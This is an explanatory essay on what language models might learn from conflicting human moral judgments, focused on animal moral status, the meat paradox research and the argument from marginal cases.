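# What Language Models Learn from Inconsistent Human Moral Reasoning

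## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns most of its abilities from text that people wrote. That text includes many moral judgments, and people do not make them consistently. The question is what a model learns from the moral judgments in its training text when they conflict.

Consider a model trained on text that includes essays by philosophers who argue that suffering matters no matter who suffers. The same text includes recipes for roast pork and pig farm reports on growth rates and feed prices, none of which mention the pig's suffering. Biologists then find an unknown animal on the sea floor that flinches when injured, guards the wound, and tastes good. Neither the essays nor the recipes mention it. A user asks the model whether it would be all right to farm the animal, and each of three answers would fit something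 in the training text. The model might answer that the animal can probably suffer, so farming it would need a strong justification. It might answer that people farm animals and this is one more animal. Or it might give the first answer when the user sounds like a philosopher and the second when the user asks about stocking density.

### Moral status and what it depends on

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake when others decide how to act. A fingernail has no moral status, but a dog does, because its pain is itself a reason not to kick it, whatever its owner feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes moral status from other reasons for treating a being well. Parents have a special duty to their own child, though a stranger's child has the same status. A rescuer who saves a person before a rabbit may still think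 the two have equal status, because the person may lose more by dying. People's behavior is therefore a poor guide to what status they think a being has, and a language model has little evidence besides descriptions of behavior and opinion.

On the capacity-based view, moral status depends on mental capacities such as feeling, reasoning or planning, and not on species. Its supporters disagree about which capacity counts. Immanuel Kant chose the ability to set one's own ends by reasoning. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham asked "Can they suffer?", a test that far more animals meet. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the proposed capacities come in degrees, so supporters also have to say how much is enough and whether having more counts for more. On a capacity ranking, more capable beings matter more, with no upper limit. On a capacity threshold, all beings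 above a certain level matter equally, however far above it they are. The ranking has the ugly consequence that cleverer people have a stronger right not to be killed. Defenders of the threshold have to explain why a small difference at the line matters so much when large differences above it do not matter at all.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it by comparing the attitude to racism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*. Whether someone is speciesist depends on their reason for giving those interests less weight. A farmer who discounts a pig's pain because pigs are not human is a speciesist. A farmer who discounts it because pigs cannot plan for next year is applying a capacity-based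 view, though perhaps with the wrong facts about pigs. Both farmers send the pig to slaughter, and they might well write the same farm report.

### How a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text roughly a word long, in a very large collection of text. It learns p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities come close to the patterns in the collection. This procedure does not favor true sentences over false ones, or kind sentences over cruel ones. If pork recipes usually go on to tell the cook to brown the meat, the model does well to predict that instruction.

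Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behavior. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used form. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns from the ratings, and developers adjust the first model toward outputs that would score well. The raters can reward truthfulness or helpfulness, neither of which pretraining aims at directly.

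Generalization is how a trained model behaves in cases unlike those in its training. The sea-floor animal is one test of it. Another is whether fine-tuning on one subject changes the model's behavior on others. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) presents a task based on this possibility, in which an auditor looks through a fine-tuning dataset and tries to predict what disposition, if any, a model would learn from it. The pattern may be spread across many examples and not be stated in any single one.

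### Inconsistency and disagreement

Moral views can conflict in more than one way. Sometimes the conflict is between two principles. For example, someone might believe that all humans matter equally and also that more intelligent beings matter more. Humans differ in intelligence, so that person can't consistently hold both principles.

A principle can also conflict with a judgment about a particular case. In Singer's best-known example, a child is drowning in a pond. Most people think a passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins a new suit, and the obvious principle is that one must save a life when doing so takes little sacrifice. Yet many of the same people think it fine to spend spare money on luxuries when that money could feed a starving child abroad. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, calls such a pair of responses practically inconsistent, meaning that they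 would lead to mutually exclusive actions if the two cases were the same case. Because the responses concern different children, they contradict each other logically only if one adds that the cases are alike in every way that matters morally. A defender of luxury spending can deny this by saying that distance matters, or that plenty of other people could feed the starving child.

People also act against their own moral judgments. Practical Ethics' *On holding ethicists to higher moral standards* opens with the Spanish moral philosopher Adela Cortina telling a newspaper that she tries to be consistent with her convictions but that nobody is incorruptible. A shopper who judges factory farming to be wrong but buys the cheap chicken anyway is inconsistent in this way. Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. The shopper's beliefs need not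 conflict, and a diary with the sentences "I ought not to buy it" and "I bought it" would contain no logical contradiction, because both can be true. A recipe for roast pork is even further from contradicting anyone, because it contains no claim about the moral status of pigs. A reader can only infer such a claim from the practice of eating pork.

One person can have all of these problems alone. A collection of text can also be inconsistent because its authors disagree, even if each of them is consistent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Without that last group, articles could still contradict one another, but each would be internally consistent. Moral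 text contains both disagreement between people and inconsistency within individuals, in unknown proportions. An essay against eating meat and a defense of cattle ranching may come from two people with consistent views, or from one person on two different days.

Disagreement can even make the majority view incoherent when no individual's view is. Suppose three authors write about fish:

| | Whatever can suffer has moral status | Fish can suffer | Fish have moral status |
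|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three authors is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. Voting theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A model that gave the most common answer to each question would therefore give an inconsistent set of answers that none of the three authors holds.

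The kind of conflict in the text matters for training because authors who disagree with each other often also differ in vocabulary, tone and where they publish. Any of these differences can act as a selector, a feature of the context that lets a model predict which of two conflicting answers will follow. When one person writes on both sides, clues about who is writing don't help, so the selector, if there is one, has to be something like the topic or the occasion.

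### Why the text leaves the rule open

Even perfectly consistent text would not determine what a model does with new cases. A geometry puzzle shows why. If you place points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the inside into regions. When the points are placed to make as many regions as possible, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31, not the 32 that almost anyone would predict by assuming the number doubles each time. The doubling rule and the correct formula agree on the first five counts, so those counts alone can't show which one produced them.

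The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with an invented word, "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that an object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. If people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, those emeralds are also all grue. They fit the rule that all emeralds are green and the rule that all emeralds are grue equally well, but under the second rule the next emerald found will be blue. Norton (2004) notes in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the underlying worry, that a past pattern can continue in many ways, is older than Goodman.

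Machine-learning researchers meet this problem in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on the kind of data used in training. Those predictors may still behave differently on other kinds of data. Something other than the training data then has to determine which one is chosen. People choose green over grue because grue strikes them as a silly category. In training, the model's design and the details of the procedure determine which predictor results, and there is no guarantee that it is the one a person would choose.

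Moral status has the same structure. Suppose the text supports only one ordering, in which an adult human matters more than a pig and a pig more than an oyster. At least three rules fit:

| Rule | Human, pig, oyster | A non-human more capable than any human |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity ranking | fits | matters more than a human |
| Capacity threshold, with humans above the line and lesser status below it | fits | matters as much as a human |
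| Humans first, other beings by their likeness to humans | fits | matters less than a human |

More cases would help, but only up to a point. Most people give infants full protection even though infants cannot yet reason or plan, which counts against any rule that ties full status to present reasoning ability. A supporter of such a rule can reply that the capacity to develop reasoning is what counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts of this kind and notes that they include early fetuses as well as infants. The revised rule therefore fits the case of infants, but it adds a commitment about early fetuses that the case of infants neither supports nor rules out. Real training text does contain beings more capable than humans, in scripture and science fiction, so the last column of the table has some coverage. But the people who wrote those stories did not agree on an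 answer either.

### What a model learns and what it ought to learn

Researchers can test which rule a particular model has learned from text like this by giving it cases where the candidate rules disagree, but no test of the model can show which rule it ought to learn. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, make this distinction for their own system, Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. They call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people would judge. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they add that ethics needs "work from both ends", meaning that people sometimes have to change a theory to fit common opinion and sometimes have to reject common opinion as unjust.

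Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with nothing but pretraining need not be consistent. Such a model is supposed to match its training text, so if the text is incoherent, a coherent model would match it badly. Humans differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. Once developers fine-tune a model for truthfulness, they argue, it should be consistent, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

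Applying this to ethics requires a further step, because philosophers dispute whether moral judgments are true or false in the way that "Paris is in France" is true. The raters also pose a problem. They come from the same public whose moral reasoning is inconsistent, so their ratings may reward the inconsistency that fine-tuning is supposed to remove.

Consistency alone does not determine whether a person should change their principles or their behavior. Someone whose principle about animal suffering conflicts with what they eat can become consistent by changing their diet or by dropping the principle. The best-known philosophical ideal for deciding which to change is reflective equilibrium, the state reached when a person's judgments and principles have been adjusted to each other until they fit. Consistency is a much weaker standard, which a model would fully meet if it treated animal suffering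 as irrelevant in every context, including essays.

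## What people say about animals and what they do

*A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox* (Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 1,024 Americans in which 54% said they were very or somewhat concerned about the welfare of animals used to produce food. It also cites British estimates that 90 to 97% of people eat meat. If both figures held in one country, at least 44% of people would both express concern about farm animals and eat meat.

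Psychologists usually explain the meat paradox through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behavior clashes with their values. According to the theory, people can relieve it by changing the behavior, changing the values, or hiding the clash from themselves. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, named the paradox and tested one way of hiding the clash. They suspected that people who eat meat withdraw moral concern from animals and deny that animals can suffer.

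One of the researchers later described the experiment in The Conversation. Participants believed they were in a consumer study and ate either beef jerky or a cashew nut. They then marked the animals they thought worthy of moral concern, looked at a picture of a cow and rated its mental capacities. The beef eaters marked fewer animals and, according to the paper, gave the cow a lower moral status. The evidence about suffering is weaker. The article in The Conversation reports that the beef eaters rated the cow's mind lower, but Loughnan and colleagues report only an indirect effect. Eating beef shifted another rating, and that rating correlated with how much people thought the cow could suffer. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so most of the evidence has to come from later experiments.

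### Marking down the minds of food animals

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three studies with students at an Australian university. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 kinds of animal, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning, and rated how willing they would be to eat each one. The more mind the students saw in a kind of animal, the less edible they found it, with a correlation of −.42 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They also thought it more wrong to eat animals they credited with more mind, with a correlation of .80.

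Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the study online with 959 meat eaters and got almost the same numbers. Neither result shows a motive, since people may prefer to eat simpler animals. Both correlations compare animals with one another. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead, those who saw more mind in animals were hardly less willing to eat them, with a correlation of −.06.

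The second study tried to change people's ratings. Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat eaters a cow and a sheep, each standing in grass. They described one as about to move to another paddock and the other as about to go to an abattoir, and participants rated the mind of each on a seven-point scale. Participants gave the animal bound for the abattoir a lower rating, which psychologists call mind denial. Everyone saw the grazing animal first, so tiredness or second thoughts could have produced the drop. Jacobs and colleagues kept that order. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) varied it in the first of its two studies and still found a drop.

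| Study | Meat eaters | What they saw of the slaughter | Mind rating, grazing animal | Mind rating, animal bound for slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | text only | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | text only | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | text and picture | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 117 | text and picture | 4.94 | 4.76 |
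| Tan and colleagues, second study | 115 | text only | 5.01 | 4.97 |

Only the drop in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The published effect sizes make the studies' results look more different than they are. Jacobs and colleagues give d = 0.40 for the original and d = 0.30 for their replication, where d is the average change divided by how much the change varies from person to person. Tan and colleagues report about 0.15 for the groups that saw pictures, but they seem to have divided by the spread of the ratings themselves, which gives a smaller number for the same drop.

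"Denial" is a strong word for a difference of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Meat eaters who had just read that a cow would be killed and butchered still rated its mental capacities above the midpoint.

The third study by Bastian and colleagues comes closest to testing the motive. The 120 students who completed it first rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Later they wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to eat the meat afterward and others expected an apple. While the experimenter fetched cutlery, the students rated the mind of the other animal. Ratings barely changed among students expecting an apple (4.40 to 4.38) but fell among those expecting meat (4.31 to 4.03). Both groups had written about meat production, so thinking about animals as products can't alone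 explain the difference.

If discomfort caused the lower ratings, the students expecting meat should have felt bad at some point. They reported slightly more negative feeling than the others, 2.03 against 1.84 on the mood scale, but a gap that size could easily be chance. Bastian and colleagues reply that these students had already lowered their ratings of the animal before describing their mood, and that this had relieved their discomfort. As evidence, they note that the students who lowered their ratings most felt least bad, though the correlation was weak (−.19). They may be right, but on this reasoning either result would fit the theory, because people who don't feel bad can be said to have already resolved the conflict. Tan and colleagues found the same link between mind denial and feeling better in their second study, though not in their first. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the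 roast-meat study.

### What sets off the conflict and how people reduce it

Gradidge and colleagues reviewed 73 articles available up to May 2020, 32 of which looked at what triggers the conflict. The most common trigger, in eight articles, was a reminder that meat comes from an animal, such as a photograph of the animal or the word "pig" in place of "pork". Four articles used reminders of suffering, and one used exposure to vegetarians. In seven articles, describing an animal as edible led people to distance themselves from it. Bratanova (2011) found that classing an animal as food lowers people's estimate of how much it can suffer. Hearing that the unknown animal on the sea floor tastes good would therefore lower people's estimate of its capacity to suffer.

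The simplest defense is to avoid the subject. People can refuse to watch slaughterhouse footage, or they can dissociate, which means thinking about meat without thinking of the animal it came from. Gradidge and colleagues count 19 articles on avoidance and dissociation. The way shops and restaurants present meat partly determines how easy it is to dissociate. Americans dissociate more than Ecuadorians, who often get their meat with the head still attached.

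When a reminder does register, people need a way to respond to it. In 34 of the articles, they denied that animals have some valuable quality, such as intelligence or the ability to feel pain. This includes mind denial, but people can also accept that an animal has a quality and then disregard it. In 2016 experiments described by Gradidge and colleagues, Piazza and Loughnan told people how intelligent various animals were. People gave a fictional or rarely eaten animal higher moral status when they learned it was intelligent, but learning the same about pigs had no such effect. The participants seem to have used something like a capacity-based view, except when judging an animal they ate.

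In 31 articles people justified eating meat as natural, normal, necessary or nice, reasons known as the 4Ns. They mentioned the circle of life, religious tradition, health and taste. In 20 articles they denied or obscured the harm that meat does to animals, and in 17 they disparaged vegetarians. Very few people changed what they ate, and those changes might not last. In one experiment people felt uncomfortable after learning about meat and said they were willing to eat less of it. Within two weeks the discomfort and the willingness had faded, as people began to doubt the information or compare meat eating with worse things.

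These counts roughly show what researchers have studied, but they are a poor guide to what people most often do, because a justification that appears on a popular questionnaire will turn up in many articles. Gradidge and colleagues also report that 70 of the 73 articles support the meat paradox, but this result is skewed because the review included only articles that examined ways of reducing dissonance. Only five articles measured people's discomfort directly. All five supported the dissonance account, which is encouraging but limited evidence for a whole literature.

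### How much less animals count

All of this assumes that eating meat conflicts with meat eaters' values. Perhaps many of them believe that animals count for less. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) introduced the Speciesism Scale to measure that belief. People rate six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Scores were stable over four weeks and helped predict what people chose to eat and whether they gave to animal charities. High scorers also tended to score high on measures of racism and sexism.

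People can agree with the statements without giving reasons, however, so someone who values animals less only because their minds are simpler could agree with that item too. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of species and mental capacity in *Humans First*, a set of six studies with 2,217 participants. They used dilemmas about whether to rescue humans or animals such as chimpanzees, and varied how mentally capable each was. Most participants favored the humans even when the animals were at least as capable, which is speciesism in the strict sense.

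Participants still gave more weight to the more capable individual when other things were equal, and they cared more about capacity when judging animals than when judging humans. Several rules would fit an ordering of human, pig and oyster, and these answers look most like the one that puts humans first and ranks other beings separately. Many participants also thought that every species should put its own members first. Under that principle, a species more capable than humans could rank humans second without making a mistake.

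*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which a total of 622 adults and children aged five to nine were asked whom to save from sinking boats. The numbers of humans, dogs and pigs varied. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog as much as one person. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs over one human. Researchers have since given language models versions of these tests.

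We can't tell from a rescue choice whether people feel conflicted about eating meat. Someone might save one stranger before a hundred pigs and still think that a pig's suffering matters more than the taste of bacon, since giving up bacon doesn't require letting anyone die.

### Conflict or indifference

Buttlar and Pauer (2026), in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, report that 66.8% of meat eaters in a representative German sample felt conflicted about eating meat. They also describe studies in which researchers questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives and found that meat eaters regularly experienced dissonance. Earlier researchers had thought this was rare outside the laboratory.

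Some of that conflict comes from worries about health and the climate, but Buttlar and Pauer note that meat eaters mention animal ethics most often when they explain their ambivalence. In *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat*, Anderson and Barrett (2016) gave people identical beef jerky with different descriptions. People enjoyed it less and ate less of it when they believed it came from a factory farm. This suggests that they cared at least somewhat about the animal, although some may have expected factory-farmed beef to be of lower quality.

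About a third of the German meat eaters did not report feeling conflicted, and the indifference account may be true of them. TABLE, a website on food research, describes a study in which 90% of participants felt a moral obligation to care for the welfare of dogs but only 51% felt one toward pigs. The other 49% have little reason to feel uneasy about eating pork. Many others probably stand somewhere in between. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* (2025) reports that meat eaters' attitudes to farm animals are positive on average, though less positive than those of people who don't eat meat.

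Tan and colleagues also tested a prediction of the dissonance account. If mind denial relieves a conflict between liking meat and caring about animals, people who care more should do more of it. In their second study, none of the measures of concern for animals predicted how much people denied animals' minds. In the first, a few related traits did, but two of them had the opposite effect to the one predicted. People who favored the dominance of some groups over others, and people high in conservatism, showed more mind denial. Commitment to eating meat predicted mind denial in the second study but not in the first. This would fit a third possibility, that people adjust their beliefs to defend something they enjoy and feel little guilt while doing it.

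Indifference can't explain why people's beliefs about animals' minds change. Someone who has always thought that cows count for less has no need to lower their opinion of a cow's mind when they are about to eat beef. Ioannidou, in *Minding some animals but not others*, found a similar flexibility among vegetarians and pescatarians, who judged dairy cows differently from beef cows in ways that suited what they ate themselves. Dairy and beef cows belong to the same species and have much the same minds, so neither speciesism nor a capacity-based view would distinguish between them.

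A newer study suggests that people may acquire indifference along with their diet. Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, asked 571 Germans aged 8 to 74 whether it was okay to eat animals and gave them a version of the Speciesism Scale. Among the youngest, those who ate meat condemned meat-eating about as much as those who didn't. From around age ten, meat eaters became more likely to call it okay than not okay, and this shift was steepest at about fourteen. Their speciesism rose fastest at around seventeen. Vegetarians and vegans mostly condemned meat-eating at every age.

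One explanation is that teenagers begin choosing their own food, learn more about where it comes from, and adjust their principles to fit what they eat. If so, adults who feel no conflict may have resolved it long ago and forgotten doing so. Bastian and colleagues suggested something similar in 2012: repeated dissonance over a lifetime could change how people see the animals they eat until little discomfort is left. But Bagus and colleagues compared people of different ages and did not follow the same people as they grew up. Teenagers who kept their childhood view may have stopped eating meat and so moved into the group that doesn't eat it. Others may have picked up the adult view from the adults around them without feeling any conflict. The researchers also recruited some of their adults through forums for vegetarians and vegans, whose members probably have firmer views than most people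 who don't eat meat.

Some people may hold both views and never feel the need to choose. In a 2019 study, Panagiotou and Kadianaki found participants who called meat sustainable in an interview and unsustainable in a focus group. Others cared about octopuses but not about kangaroos or ostriches. Panagiotou and Kadianaki argue that people learn several ways of talking about meat from their culture and use whichever suits the setting, without discomfort. Gradidge and colleagues count the study among the three that offer evidence against dissonance, but respond that switching in this way could be another strategy for reducing it. That may be right, but a theory that can explain away every apparent exception is hard to test. For now, the fairest reading is that many meat eaters feel a real conflict some of the time, others feel none, and both groups adjust their beliefs about animals' minds slightly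 to fit what they eat.

### What reaches the page

These psychologists studied people, not text, so applying their findings to training data requires inference. Many people who state moral principles in that data probably mean them. People who tell a survey that they worry about farm animals gain little by lying, and someone who writes a sincere essay against cruelty may still eat chicken.

What people do to animals shows up in text differently from what they say about them. People dissociate meat from animals by not mentioning the animal, so the more they do this, the less they write about slaughter when they write about food. Words like "pork" and "livestock" help them discuss pigs at length without picturing one. If a recipe never mentions the pig, a reader can't tell whether the cook thinks pigs don't matter or would rather not think about them.

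Justifications are harder to handle because many of them look like information. Someone might write "Fish don't feel pain" because they learned it in a biology course, or partly because they want to keep eating fish, and the sentence would read the same either way. Text written to defend a habit could therefore bias what a model learns about animals' minds and their moral status. The experiments provide no good estimate of how large this bias would be. The measured shift in each person was small and may have been brief, but small shifts in the same direction could add up across millions of writers.

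For the people who called meat sustainable in an interview and unsustainable in a focus group, the view they expressed would depend on the occasion. Age matters too. The German children who condemned meat-eating while eating meat were about eight to ten years old, and children that age write very little of the text in training collections. Adults write most of it, and most of them have already come to accept eating meat.

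## Whether the stated principles contradict the practice

A common defense of eating pork is that pigs lack the mental abilities that people have. Someone who relies on it probably accepts these four claims:

1. How a being may be treated depends on its mental capacities, not its species.
2. Some humans have capacities no greater than a pig's.
3. Killing those humans for food is wrong.
4. Killing pigs for food is permissible.

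The claims cannot all be true. Suppose Tom is one of the humans in claim 2, a man with very severe brain damage from birth. According to claim 4, a farmer may kill a pig for food. According to claim 1, only a difference in mental capacities could make it wrong to treat Tom the same way. Tom has no mental capacity that the pig lacks, so the farmer may kill Tom for food too, which contradicts claim 3.

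The derivation assumes that a being never deserves more protection because it has less of a capacity, which few people would dispute. It also sets side effects aside. Killing Tom would devastate his parents, but most people who accept claim 3 think it would be wrong to kill him even if he had no family and nobody ever found out.

Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and versions of it go back at least to Porphyry in the third century. In the version in Tanner (2011), *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, animals and humans who are not rational either both matter morally or both don't, so people who think these humans matter cannot consistently dismiss animals for not being rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* applies the same reasoning to experiments. If it is wrong to experiment on humans who lack self-consciousness,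 a lack of self-consciousness can't be enough to justify experimenting on animals. Faunalytics' *Species Overlap* reports that the philosopher Oscar Horta prefers the name "species overlap" because calling any human marginal is inappropriate and causes misunderstandings.

Some people eat pork while believing they shouldn't, so eating it does not by itself commit anyone to claim 4. But Kahane and Caviola write in *Are the Folk Utilitarian about Animals?* that most people think eating meat is permissible, and that many find this too obvious to need a justification. Claim 1 is less widely shared, as the rescue dilemmas showed. Someone who puts humans first whatever their capacities has no contradiction to resolve, but everyone else has to give up one of the claims.

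### Stop killing pigs

Peter Singer rejects claim 4. His principle of equal consideration gives similar interests the same weight regardless of species. If a wound hurts a pig as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains count equally. A diner's pleasure in bacon is small compared with what a pig suffers on a factory farm. The principle does not make a pig's life worth as much as a person's, because a person with plans for the next ten years may lose more by dying. Singer's case against pork therefore depends heavily on how the pigs live.

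People can reject claim 4 without giving animals equal weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan ranks animals below people and still calls our treatment of them a "moral horror of unspeakable proportions", as Kahane and Caviola report. Someone could give a pig's pain a tenth of the weight of a human's and reach the same verdict on factory farms.

Kagan does object to Singer's principle, though. GREEA, a research group on animal ethics, summarizes the objection as a dilemma in *New paper of F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »*. On one reading the principle has counterexamples, and on the other Singer's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, describes a related complaint about plants. Kagan thinks it obvious that a plant has an interest in water, yet Singer counts only the interests of beings that can feel. If Singer can justify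 leaving out plants only by intuition, a meat eater can ask why a different intuition shouldn't justify discounting pigs.

DeGrazia doubts that plants have interests. A car runs better with oil, but nobody owes it oil for its own sake, and plants may be no different. This is a good reply about plants, but it doesn't answer someone who agrees that pigs have interests and thinks those interests count for less.

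Equal weight also has consequences that many of its supporters would find hard to accept. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the view that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they count for 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. Even if the chance that insects feel that much is only one in ten, they outweigh humanity by about a hundred to one. One of the two is tempted to accept that humanity deserves less priority, while the other would rather change any principle that implies this. A supporter of equal weight could deny that tiny amounts of suffering add up across individuals, but would then have to explain why the suffering of pigs adds up when that of insects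 does not.

### Accept less protection for some humans

Rejecting claim 3 would also remove the contradiction. None of the philosophers discussed here recommends eating people, but some accept that humans with lesser capacities have weaker protection. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who holds that moral status rises with capacity and that smarter people therefore have "more of a right to live". Singer's position partly supports this view. If the wrong of killing depends on what the individual loses, painlessly killing a human who has no plans or sense of a future is less wrong than killing one who has both. The philosopher Bernard Williams joked that Singer and opponents of abortion both argue "if abortion, then infanticide", which the opponents take as an objection and Singer as an encouragement.

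Savulescu thinks ordinary practice supports his view. Doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, which he takes to show that we do not value human life as such. Grau doubts that the practice shows this, and a family can agree to stop treatment while still valuing the patient a great deal. Grau also cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no mental capacities, so people must have some other reason for refusing to eat one.

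The main objection to this way out is that most people are surer of claim 3 than of any theory that conflicts with it. G. E. Moore answered skeptics similarly by saying he was more certain that he had hands than that their premises were true. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a dispute about whether this kind of reply works for moral status. Jeff McMahan argues that even firm convictions need scrutiny when they clash with other deep convictions, and Singer gives them no weight by default. Claim 3 is somewhat suspect, since everyone who believes it belongs to the species it protects. But claim 4 is even more convenient for people who eat pork every week, so anyone who distrusts self-serving convictions should give up claim 4 before claim 3.

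### Let species count

When people feel pressured by the argument, claim 1 may be the one they are most likely to drop. Kahane and Caviola cite a 2019 finding by François Jaquet that ethical arguments for vegetarianism made meat eaters endorse speciesism more than health arguments did.

Williams gave this position its best-known defense in "The Human Prejudice". As Grau explains it, Williams starts from the demand that anyone who favors humans must justify doing so. The usual justification appeals to language, culture or reason, and Williams asks why those should count. Perhaps they count because they matter to us, but being human matters to us too. The alternative is that they are simply better than, say, the remarkable abilities of insects. Williams thinks this makes sense only if our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe", and the universe doesn't favor anything. Appealing to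 these abilities therefore gives no firmer foundation for favoring humans than just saying "it's a human being".

Williams then imagines aliens, smarter and better than we are, who conclude that removing us, or at least our prejudices and some of our culture, would improve the universe. Someone who believes only capacities matter seems to have no moral ground for resisting. Williams thinks humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger one.

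Singer answers that if a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with what is right rather than with our tribe. His answer draws on the strongest objection to Williams, that people have used group loyalty to excuse terrible things. Williams knew this, but he replied that racists who try to justify themselves usually invent facts about other races, while people who favor humans rarely offer any further reason. He conceded that this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans is not a prejudice, and it does little to reassure anyone who suspects that it is one.

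Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes and interbreeding. He says we would hardly care if half our neighbors turned out to be made of silicon. Grau replies that the idea of a human being is much older than genetics and that the silicon neighbors would still count as human in the ordinary sense. That seems right, but it leaves open how different from us something could be and still count as human in that sense.

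Some people appeal to relationships instead of species. They say that humans love and feel solidarity with one another but have no such bond with pigs. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* points out that some humans have nobody who loves them, just as some lack the ability to reason. If Tom had no family or friends, a rule based on affection would protect him less than it would protect a popular dog.

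Even if Williams is right, claim 4 does not follow, because giving up claim 1 allows species to matter without settling how much. *Humanism* (2019), which takes a similar position on species, argues that humans have rights against us that other animals lack, and that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth. Someone could accept all of this and still refuse to eat pork. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

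### Count what a being could have been

Claim 2 compares the capacities that Tom and the pig have now, which may leave something out. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that most people are not really speciesists. His example, from a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, is Superman, whom nobody considers less important for coming from another planet. Kagan concludes that people care about persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

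Tom is not a person in this sense, so Kagan adds the category of a modal person, a being that is not a person and can no longer become one but could have been one. Tom would have become a person if his brain had developed normally, whereas no pig could have. Kagan suggests that this gives Tom a higher status than the pig, though perhaps a lower one than a person's. This view stays close to claim 1 but broadens "mental capacities" to include those a being might have had.

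Critics doubt that a being can have a higher moral status just because it could have been a person. DeGrazia compares the missed possibility to a field goal that a football kicker misses but would normally make. Fans may regret the miss more because he could easily have scored, but the team still gets no points. DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If a being could not have started life with different genes, only the infant who had the accident could have been a person. Kagan's view would then give that infant a higher status, even though neither will ever feel anything.

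McMahan argues in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that Kagan's definition excludes healthy babies because they can still become persons. It would therefore seem to rank an infant born without most of its brain above a healthy one. Kagan could avoid this by including beings that still have the potential to become persons, but then a mature fetus might matter more than a severely impaired adult, which McMahan thinks most people would reject. Dogs might also qualify under the wider definition if a gene treatment could make their brains grow until, after several years, they became persons. Every dog that could have the treatment would gain status as soon as it became available, though nothing about the dogs had changed. McMahan considers whether a baby's potential differs because it comes from within, but concludes that this is only a matter of degree.

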